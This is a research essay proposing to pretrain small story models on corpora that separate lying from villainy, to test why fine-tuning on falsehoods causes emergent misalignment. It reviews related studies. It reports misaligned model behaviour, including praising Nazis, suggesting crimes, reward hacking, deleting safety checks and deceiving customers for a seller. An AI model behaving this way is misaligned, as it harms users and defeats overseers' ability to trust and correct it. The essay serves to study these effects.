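# Pretraining small models on stories that separate lying from villainy

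## The question and the proposed experiment

Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers often train a finished model further on a small set of examples. If the answers in those examples are wrong, the model sometimes becomes harmful on subjects the examples didn't cover. This can happen even when the wrong answers aren't dangerous in themselves. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) got the effect from false answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport. It is puzzling that training a model on harmless errors, such as wrong sums, should change how it answers questions about other subjects.

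One explanation is the text the model was pretrained on. If the character who lies in most stories is also the character who does harm, a model may learn lying and villainy as parts of one kind of character. Training it to state falsehoods would then make the whole character more likely, including its cruelty. If this is right, a model pretrained on stories in which heroes lie as often as villains should be able to learn to lie without becoming harmful in other ways. The proposed experiment would test this by training such a model from scratch.

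### Pretraining, fine-tuning and personas

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen dataset, for instance to make a general model better at reading medical scans. The fine-tuning dataset is usually many orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining text, which is part of why the side effects of fine-tuning have surprised people.

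A persona is a pattern of character traits that a model has learned from text and can take on when it writes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends can still have a single persona, provided their values stay the same. Some researchers suspect that pretraining teaches personas because working out who is speaking makes the next line easier to predict. According to the plain-language account of OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), some of these personas are honest and helpful, while others are careless or misleading.

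Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset and extends beyond that dataset's subject. The best-known case dates from February 2025 and comes from Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. The data did not label the code as unsafe. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis and suggested that a bored user take expired medication. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning almost never did.

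In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the effect under a wider range of training conditions. They attribute it to a misaligned persona that the model learned in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad medical advice strengthens. This doesn't explain why the model associates bad advice with that persona. For falsehoods, the explanation under test is that they appeared together with misaligned characters in the pretraining text.

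### Writing everything a model learns from

Testing a claim about pretraining text requires changing the text and training a model again. For a long time this looked hopeless with small models, because they wrote such poor English that there was little behaviour to study. Models with around 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write coherently for more than a few words.

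In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) suspected that small models write incoherently as much because of the breadth of their training text as because of their size. A model trained on an encyclopedia has to store a vast number of facts along with the grammar. So they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a corpus of stories, each two or three paragraphs long, in words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand.

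The difficulty was getting varied stories, because a language model given the same request repeatedly writes much the same story, even at settings that increase randomness. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words. For each story, they drew one verb, one noun and one adjective at random and required the writing model to use all three. They also drew at random from a list of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. One request combined "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" with a dialogue and a bad ending, and GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl whose decorations end up under a collapsed roof.

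Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on this corpus, learned to write several consistent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. To grade them, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, let each model finish the stories, and had GPT-4 mark the results as a teacher would. In one opening, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A model with 28 million parameters wrote that the soup was bitter, and that Tom apologised and found some bread and cheese. GPT2-XL, an older general model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote a confused quarrel. The smallest models still lose track of the story. In one prompt, a girl asks her mother for a dog, is told no, and "instead" asks for something. A model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

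Training such a model typically takes less than a day on a single graphics processor, so an experimenter can train many of them. Others have since used the same approach. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026), for example, is a corpus of children's stories in Indian languages for models of 10 to 200 million parameters.

This setup suits the question because the experimenter has the complete list of what the model learned from. If no hero in the corpus ever lies, the model has seen no examples of lying heroes. The random list of story features is also an obvious place to intervene, since "the hero tells a lie" could go on it as easily as "bad ending". The drawback is that a model that knows only nursery stories is narrow. It cannot give bad medical advice, for example, so any harm it does has to show up in the stories it tells.

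### The experiment in outline

Two definitions keep the design honest. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes untrue and makes in order to deceive. A villain is a character who harms others in the story, and a hero is one who helps them, whether or not either of them lies. Here is a story, invented for illustration, in which the liar is the villain:

> Mia lost her red kite. Tom had found it in the long grass. "Did you see my kite?" asked Mia. "No," said Tom. When she had gone, Tom took the kite and broke it. Mia had nothing to fly, and she cried.

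And here the liar is the hero:

> Mia lost her red kite. Tom had found it in the long grass. "Did you see my kite?" asked Mia. "No," said Tom. The kite was torn, and he wanted to surprise her. After she left, Tom mended the kite. In the morning it was at her door, and she laughed.

The stories are word-for-word identical through the lie and differ only in what Tom does with the kite afterward. A full set also needs honest versions, in which Tom answers "Yes" and then either gives her the kite or breaks it in front of her.

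The experimenter makes three corpora by mixing these four kinds of story in different proportions. In the coupled corpus, villains lie much more often than heroes. In the decoupled corpus, villains and heroes lie equally often, and in the reversed corpus, heroes lie more often. The numbers below are invented and describe a toy corpus of 1,000 stories. Each story has one main character, and half of these characters are villains.

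| Corpus | Villains who lie | Heroes who lie | Share of liars who are villains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| Decoupled | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% |
| Reversed | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 10% |

Every row contains 500 lies and 500 villains, so if the models later behave differently, the cannot be that one learned from more lying or more cruelty overall. The quantity of interest is in the last column. Half of all characters are villains, and in the decoupled corpus a lie does not change the chance that its speaker is one. In the coupled corpus, a single lie raises that chance from 50% to 90%.

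The experimenter pretrains models from scratch on each corpus, then fine-tunes them all on the same falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the stories taught, such as "snow is hot". Matched copies are fine-tuned on true statements instead, to show how much of any change comes from fine-tuning itself. Every model then continues story openings unrelated to the falsehoods, and a judge model (a language model that labels text) records how often the characters turn harmful. The spillover is the rise in harm caused by the falsehoods. Each condition needs several runs with different seeds, or random starting points. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up questions to the insecure-code work, Betley's group warn that models with identical fine-tuning but different seeds differ in how misaligned they become.

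If the explanation is right, the coupled models should show a clear spillover and the decoupled models little or none. The reversed models are a harder test because training them on falsehoods should push them toward heroes and might even make their characters kinder, which most other accounts would not predict. A spillover of equal size in all three would be strong evidence against the explanation, at least for models this small.

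The experiment would also be inconclusive if even the coupled models showed no spillover, since there would be none for the other corpora to remove. This could well happen, because story models are far smaller than the models in the insecure-code work, where the smaller models showed less of the effect. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it at lower rates than the larger GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o mini did not show it at all unless the questions asked for code.

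### Why existing models cannot settle the matter

Comparing existing models would be far cheaper than training new ones, but nobody can change the text those models learned from, and for commercial models such as GPT-4o, outsiders do not even know what that text was. For this reason, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, call pretraining a fixed sunk cost. They judge that systematically varying the composition of natural-language pretraining text would take more computing power than a single study has available. Using a corpus of nursery stories reduces the computing power needed, but leaves out most of the language.

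Some developers do publish their pretraining text, so researchers can search it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) took internal features that drive emergent misalignment in four open models, looked for the web documents that best match them, and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. This fits the explanation under test and shows where the villain persona may come from, but it doesn't show whether a model would still turn harmful if the villains in its pretraining text had been honest. Searching a corpus cannot answer that, because the corpus contains only the stories people happened to write.

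Researchers in the area acknowledge this gap. In their 2025 seminar slides, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues state that they make hypotheses about pretraining but ran no pretraining experiments. They also offer a different explanation of emergent misalignment. A model can learn to give bad medical advice and nothing worse, but only if the training penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, it becomes harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues found that this general solution fits the training data with a smaller change to the model and is less sensitive to disturbance.

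The two explanations may not compete. The general solution also had the larger effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text, so it may be easy to learn because that text ties bad advice to bad character. Or it may be easy to learn for reasons unrelated to stories. Comparing coupled with decoupled models would help distinguish these possibilities, but further fine-tuning of one fixed model seems unlikely to help.

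### Whether anyone has run it

Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found no published run of the full experiment, though several studies include parts of it.

The closest study that uses stories is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which gave human characters chosen traits and found that an AI assistant picked up those traits from the stories. However, it fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, which had already been through ordinary pretraining, with whatever links between lying and villainy it contains. Askin and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch and varied the training mixture, but they used an artificial language that has no liars or villains and where "misaligned" is an arbitrary label for one of two valid answers.

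*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used real language and models of 6.9 billion parameters. It varied how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly, rather than which characters lie. More text about well-behaved AI made the models better behaved, but a member of the team later reported that it did not protect them against emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on risky advice. Adding good characters to the text may therefore not be enough if bad behaviour is still evidence of a bad character.

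That report appears in a comment on the closest published proposal, *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored to get credit without doing the task properly. The post suggests pretraining on text about AI systems that cheat in this way but are otherwise good, so that a model that later learns to cheat can adopt a harmless character. The reasoning behind the decoupled corpus is very nearly the same, with lying in place of cheating. The commenter added that the team was trying something similar, with modestly positive results so far.

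*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related idea by changing the text used in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller, selected body of text, and then fine-tuning on risky advice. In one condition, the rate of misaligned answers outside the subject of that advice was 0.17, compared with 0.41 without the change. The text a model gets before fine-tuning can therefore reduce the resulting misalignment, though much of it remained here.

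## What fine-tuning on falsehoods does to existing models

Published results differ on how reliably fine-tuning ordinary models on falsehoods causes misaligned behaviour beyond the training topic. One model gave misaligned answers to most test questions after training on very wrong arithmetic, while two others, trained on incorrect advice about health, careers and cars, gave almost none. The studies used different falsehoods and models, and they did not all count the same behaviour as misaligned.

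### Answers of increasing wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues varied how wrong the training answers were. They told a model to give wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, then had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated the wrongness of every answer on a ten-point scale, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. A set of correct answers served as the control.

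In one arithmetic problem the right answer is 108. The lowest-level answer has an error in the last step and gives 110, while the middle-level one is based on a misreading of the quantities and gives 324. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, the model answered Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle one and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" at the highest. The ratings are clearly rough, since it is hard to see why London is more wrong than Madrid, but the lowest and highest levels do differ.

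The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked them questions unrelated to the training data. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most wrong. The other three subjects showed the same trend. Scores on a general knowledge test mostly stayed steady, so the fine-tuning had not simply damaged the model.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the trend to belief, saying that a model becomes more misaligned the less it believes the answers it learns to give. They define belief by two measurements. The first is a multiple-choice question that offers the true answer alongside one wrong answer from each level. They rotate the options through the letters A to F and average the probability that the model gives each option, so that a preference for one letter cannot distort the result. The second is a truthfulness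 probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and scores how strongly they mark a statement as true.

After fine-tuning, the models answered open questions incorrectly but still put more probability on the true answer in the multiple-choice test. The paper calls this belief conflict "internal inconsistency". At least by this measure, such a model resembles a liar more than someone who is mistaken.

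The more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could distinguish them from the truth after fine-tuning. The model still favoured the truth on the multiple-choice test, so only that test shows it retaining the true answer. Very wrong answers contain more mistakes than mildly wrong ones, and are more absurd and harder to believe. The design doesn't separate these differences, so any of them might account for the trend in the probe's results.

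### One false fact at a time

A second experiment in the same paper avoids much of this problem by changing a single fact. The researchers began with 20 facts and kept the 12 for which the probe showed the untrained model clearly favoured the truth. For each fact, they wrote questions that did not assume either version and had a model answer them as if the false version were true. One false version was that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership and the country never left. Models fine-tuned on matching answers with the true fact gave misaligned answers at the same rate as before.

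All the models trained on a false fact asserted it when asked new questions, so they differed mainly in how much of the old belief survived. The researchers measured this with the probe:

> surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated statements

A large positive value means the truth still ranks above the falsehood inside the model. A value near or below zero means the falsehood has replaced it. Surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on the questions written by Betley's group, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and at 0.77 on a second set of questions. These correlations are strong but come from a dozen facts. One of them, about Pluto, produced more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted, and the paper excludes it when reporting the 0.96 in a comparison of two framings.

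The result also fits poorly with the first experiment, in which misalignment was highest where the probe had the most trouble telling the trained answers from the truth. In this experiment, it was highest where the probe could still tell them apart. Belief conflict may well matter in both cases, but the probe does not measure it consistently across them.

The comparison of framings tests whether the same falsehood does less damage if the model comes to believe it. In the "instructed-false" version, the model that wrote the training answers was told to base them on the false claim and never admit it was false. In the "immersive-false" version, it was given a description of a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences. The immersive version caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two versions tied on one set of questions and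 the immersive version did better on the other. For several facts the gap was tiny.

This is perhaps the best evidence that belief matters, because both versions teach the same false claim. But belief cannot be the only difference between them, because misalignment rose more slowly in the immersive models even at equal levels of surviving belief.

The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the fine-tuned models saw only questions and answers. Any difference between the two versions must therefore come from the wording of the answers. A classifier that only counts words could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time, though it did little better than chance on a fact it had not seen. Answers written under an instruction to deceive may carry faint traces of deceit, and the fine-tuned model may learn from these traces as well as from the false claim.

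Neither version contained much that a reader would call harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any of the false-fact datasets it screened, compared with about 76% of a set of bad medical advice.

The evidence has limits, which the paper acknowledges. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Other methods may implant beliefs more or less deeply. The models came from only two families, Qwen and Gemma.

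### Incorrect advice and the toxic persona

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI filled part of that gap by updating all of GPT-4o's parameters. They generated 6,000 user requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. For a user with nosebleeds after the sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommended more time in the sauna. The subtly wrong one recommended a daily aspirin to thin the blood, which sounds more like medical advice but could make the bleeding worse.

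Training on wrong answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. In an example OpenAI published, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. The effects were similar across fields, so bad advice about mathematics caused roughly as much misalignment as bad advice about health, although only the health advice is likely to injure anyone.

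Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may be compatible with the finding that wronger answers do more damage, because the lowest level in the arithmetic data consists of nearly right answers, whereas OpenAI's "subtle" answers each make several confident false claims. The scoring also affects the comparison, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which OpenAI's grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

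Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, without giving it wrong answers to copy. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. Misalignment appeared again when the grader rewarded incorrect answers. Because the model received only a score, traces of a deceitful instruction are less likely to explain the whole effect. This result doesn't settle the question for the single-fact experiment, which used different data and a different kind of training.

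Real datasets usually contain some errors among mostly correct material, so the researchers also tested mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, while for code it took 75%. Smaller shares are not necessarily safe. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. General questions can therefore miss misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the training data.

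Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, many of which a person can interpret. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then tested each one by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Strengthening one of them made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This feature separated every misaligned model in the study's main comparison from the aligned ones.

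The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature because the web text that activates it most contains quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime pilot laughing about firing on a crowd, or a fan fiction character who plans to trap Harry Potter into marriage. Several other features that control misalignment concern sarcasm or conflict in fiction. Activation of the toxic persona feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misalignment appeared in the test answers. Measuring such features could be useful in a small model whose behaviour changes too little to detect.

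Ordinary human mistakes had a different effect. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong mathematics solutions that people had written, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent, and the toxic persona feature's activation hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that honest mistakes, unlike deliberate errors, do not lead a model to take on the character of a liar, because human-written text made the models incoherent whether it was correct or not, and the researchers stopped training early to avoid this.

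### A study that found almost no harm

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two smaller models on OpenAI's incorrect advice about health, careers and cars. Both models scored close to zero on misalignment. The researchers then had GPT-5, playing an evil assistant, answer the same user questions. Training on those answers gave both models much higher scores.

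They conclude that emergent misalignment comes mainly from learning a character, and that errors alone do much less. The claim about character is plausible and fits the toxic persona feature, but the comparison is lopsided. When a user had a sore ankle, the evil assistant expressed delight at the prospect of chronic pain and advised letting the problem "fester and worsen". A model trained on 6,000 such answers has learned malice directly, so it unsurprisingly sounds malicious on other subjects. The near-zero score for incorrect advice is more puzzling, because the same kind of data made GPT-4o misaligned.

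| Study | Models | Source of the wrong answers | Measure of misalignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | The model itself, under instruction | Share of answers judged misaligned | 4% to over 60% in mathematics |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | OpenAI's models | Share of answers rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for evil | Broad misalignment in all eight fields |
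| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B | OpenAI's advice data | Score from 0 to 100 for evil | Near zero |

Scoring probably explains only a little of the difference. The last two studies give their judge models nearly identical instructions, which require a clear intent to harm or an endorsement of something illegal or unethical. However, OpenAI's grader discards garbled, off-topic and absurd answers and draws new ones. The judge in the smaller study can only give a number or record a refusal, so a rambling answer would count as harmless and lower the average.

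Too little training is also unlikely to be the reason. Su and colleagues made three passes over the data in batches of two, whereas OpenAI made one pass in batches of 64. Su and colleagues' models did change, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell across subjects. Perhaps these models learned to be wrong in general without learning to be malicious.

Model size might explain the disagreement. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. But there can't be a strict size threshold, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also reported their belief experiment in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent. Another difference is that the smaller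 models learned from text written by other models, while Qwen3.6-27B learned from its own. No one seems to have varied these factors one at a time on the same data, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

### Dishonesty without wider harm

All these scores measure malice or harm, so a model that learned to lie more often but did nothing else wrong could still score perfectly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured dishonesty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the near-zero study, on insecure code, incorrect mathematics or incorrect medical advice, with a normal version of each dataset for comparison.

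The first test was MASK, a benchmark designed to separate lying from ignorance. A model first answers a plain question, to establish what it believes, and is then put in a situation that gives it a reason to say otherwise. In one case, a model acknowledged that an investigation had found harmful substances in a product, then told customers the product was healthy when acting for the seller. On one part of the benchmark, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. For medical advice, the figures were 38.0 and 55.1. Most of the other comparisons also showed lower honesty after training on incorrect data, although the mathematics data had the opposite effect on a part about disinformation.

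The second test, DeceptionBench, compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer and counts cases where the reasoning keeps to what the model believes but the answer contradicts it. The evidence from this test is weaker. Fine-tuning on severely wrong medical advice gave a deception rate of 34.5%, compared with 22.2% for normal advice, but the rate was already 26.9% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on severely insecure code left that initial rate almost unchanged. Some of the benchmark's categories also seem to contain very few cases. One probably has about 16, given rates such as 6.25% and 31.25%, so a single answer would change its rate by about six points.

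Hu and colleagues also mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. Just 1% reduced the honesty score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by a quarter, but Llama's by only 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports substantial dishonesty from mixtures with 1–5% bad data. Llama's results on DeceptionBench showed no clear trend. There was less deception with 5% bad data than with none, and less with 50% than with 30%.

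Even with these reservations, the result contrasts sharply with that of Su and colleagues. The same 8-billion-parameter model showed almost no malice after fine-tuning on one set of wrong health advice, but became markedly less honest after fine-tuning on another. The datasets differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that dishonesty can spread without malice.

Two results from Wang and colleagues support this. First, they trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests, and examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they did not have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Second, steering GPT-4o by strengthening its toxic persona feature made it recommend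 more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did make it state more falsehoods. They also found a separate feature for deception, which is active when one character lies to another.

This fits poorly with a simple version of the explanation under test, in which lying and villainy are parts of a single character. At least in GPT-4o, they appear to be partly separate, and strengthening one doesn't always strengthen the other. But the broad harm that follows from fine-tuning on incorrect advice suggests that a looser link exists.

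A single misalignment score cannot reveal such a link. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made this point in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* with a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, hallucination (making up facts), dangerous content and hostility to humans. Across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but very different scores on the individual behaviours. They also report a behaviour separately if the fine-tuning data directly targeted it, since an increase in that behaviour only reflects what the training taught. The same rule should apply to the story models. If their characters lie more after fine-tuning on falsehoods, the training has worked as intended, and only an increase in the harm characters do to one another would count as spillover.

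## How a link between lying and villainy could cause the spillover

Even if a model represents lying and villainy separately, it can still treat one as evidence of the other. Readers of novels do this too. If most of the liars they have met in fiction were villains, they will suspect that a new character who lies is a villain before she harms anyone. According to the character account, the explanation under test, fine-tuning on falsehoods works in much the same way.

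### Inference about a hidden character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this reasoning for AI assistants in general. According to the paper, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, meaning a range of characters and how likely each one is. Each later training example pairs a prompt with a reply and is evidence about who is replying. Personas likely to give that reply gain weight, and the others lose it.

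Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States had 38 states. Lists of birds don't mention states, but a writer who used those names probably lived when there were 38. The same reasoning explains why training on insecure code does little damage when the user has asked for such code. Writing it on request is evidence of following instructions rather than of the malice that writing it unasked would suggest.

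Wang and colleagues explain the process in terms of training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training examples. When those examples contain wrong answers, strengthening a misaligned persona lowers the loss because it makes such answers more probable, but it also strengthens the persona's other habits. The researchers also trained versions of o3-mini with rewards for bad answers. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes called themselves "AntiGPT" or mentioned having a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

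Marks and colleagues predict that if developers train a model to hide its instructions by answering untruthfully, instead of declining to share them, the model will take on a persona more willing to lie. That prediction covers only further lying. For the training to also make the model cruel, the pretraining text must link lying with harm, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that link has to be.

### A worked example

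Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7:

> odds of villain after a lie = odds of villain before the lie × (share of villains who lie ÷ share of heroes who lie)

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 characters (all the numbers here are invented). Of the 300 villains, 270 lie, and of the 700 heroes, 70 lie. Before a character speaks, the odds that it is a villain are 3 to 7. Villains are 9 times as likely to lie as heroes (90% versus 10%), so a lie raises the odds to 27 to 7, or a 79% chance that the character is a villain. This matches the count, since 270 of the 340 liars are villains. A second independent lie multiplies the odds by 9 again, which raises the chance to 97%.

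The other two corpora keep the 300 villains and 340 liars but distribute the lies differently.

| Corpus | Villains who lie | Heroes who lie | Chance of villainy after one lie | After two lies | After one true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 270 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 79% | 97% | 5% |
| Decoupled | 102 of 300 | 238 of 700 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Reversed | 30 of 300 | 310 of 700 | 9% | 2% | 41% |

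In the decoupled corpus, 34% of each group lies, so a lie leaves the chance that a character is a villain at 30%. The link depends on the ratio of the two groups' lying rates, so even a corpus full of lies doesn't teach a model to associate lying with villainy if heroes lie as often as villains.

The last column matters for the controls. The experiment compares models fine-tuned on falsehoods with copies fine-tuned on truths, but true statements are also evidence about whether a character is a villain. In the reversed corpus, where honesty is more typical of villains, fine-tuning on truths should make the characters crueller. A difference in harm between the two copies could therefore come from either kind of fine-tuning, so the experimenter would also need to measure harm before fine-tuning.

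The example shows the direction of the effect better than its size. It treats lies as independent, meaning that among characters with the same role, one lie doesn't make another more likely. If every liar in the corpus lied constantly, the chance of villainy would stay at 79% after a second lie. Applied literally to thousands of fine-tuning examples, the formula would also make villainy almost certain within the first few, yet real models trained on mildly wrong sums seldom gave misaligned answers.

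### Whether training works like inference

Bayes' rule describes how a reasoner should update, but fine-tuning adjusts parameters in small steps to lower the loss, and the result isn't guaranteed to match. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small sample of the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with the probability that Bayesian inference assigns to it. The two correlated well, with some smaller differences. An earlier theoretical paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), showed that SGD can approximate Bayesian inference with a constant step size and the right settings.

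This support is fairly general. The 2020 experiments ran until the networks made no errors on their training data, and the 2017 theory concerns a network that has settled around its best solution. Fine-tuning is often a short run on a model with a complicated training history, and neither result shows that fine-tuning updates will favour anything as specific as a persona.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the idea more directly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf computed the first fine-tuning step on insecure code, and on the same code when the user had requested it for educational purposes. If training works like inference about the author, the unrequested code should push the model further toward misaligned answers. It did so on 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that both versions shared.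 A step on harmless chat pointed toward misaligned answers more strongly than a step on insecure code did. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than those trained on the educational version, and possibly fewer. So the author's apparent intent detectably affected the first step, but other properties of the text affected it more.

Nadaf's other experiments favour the character account more clearly. To find a persona inside the model, Nadaf had it read the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of them as cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore reflected who was speaking, not what was said. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated topics. When Nadaf removed this shared component from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell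 from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared component to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

However, the model without the component also failed to learn the bad advice, which may be the only reason the spillover didn't occur. Nadaf also notes that the component came from a model that had already been instruction-trained, so the component's origin remains unknown. Training on coupled and decoupled stories can test whether it could come from pretraining text.

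Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased broad misalignment, which also fits the inference reading. If each example is evidence about character, bad advice on four subjects is harder to explain as a quirk than bad advice on one.

### Which liar, and who is speaking

The worked example also assumes that the model uses the broad category "liar", but the model might learn narrower ones. Suppose that in the decoupled corpus all 102 lying villains lie for gain and all 238 lying heroes lie to be kind. Lying in general would still not predict villainy, but every selfish liar would be a villain. If the fine-tuning falsehoods resemble selfish lies, the model could still turn harmful, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the link between lying and villainy was irrelevant.

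Large models seem to make such distinctions. Wang and colleagues found that obviously wrong advice tended to activate GPT-4o's features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. A small story model may only have the capacity to represent the broad category. It could just as well learn a crude cue, such as whether someone cries at the end.

A false statement is also not always a lie. Marks and colleagues discuss a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point either. A fine-tuning statement such as "snow is hot" could likewise come from a liar, a confused child or a narrator describing an odd world. If heroes and villains make mistakes equally often, and half of the false statements are mistakes, the chance of villainy in the coupled corpus rises to only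 55%, halfway between 30% and 79%.

Finally, the evidence has to be about the character the model will later write. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the human-written documents about villains that their search had retrieved did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses derived from the same content did. One plausible reason is that a villainous reply in the assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the assistant than a story about a villain is.

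In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on behaviours such as flattery or mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question). The further a prompt moved the model from its default persona, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another. So if the fine-tuning falsehoods look nothing like a story, the story model may learn to state them without changing its characters.

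It is also unclear how well "persona" describes the result of fine-tuning. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be or whether it will explain all of the model's behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers when they filled in questionnaires in character. Fine-tuning may therefore damage a model's ability to tell characters apart, as well as making some characters more likely. In a story model, this damage could make heroes cruel even if the model inferred nothing from their lies.

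### Belief conflict

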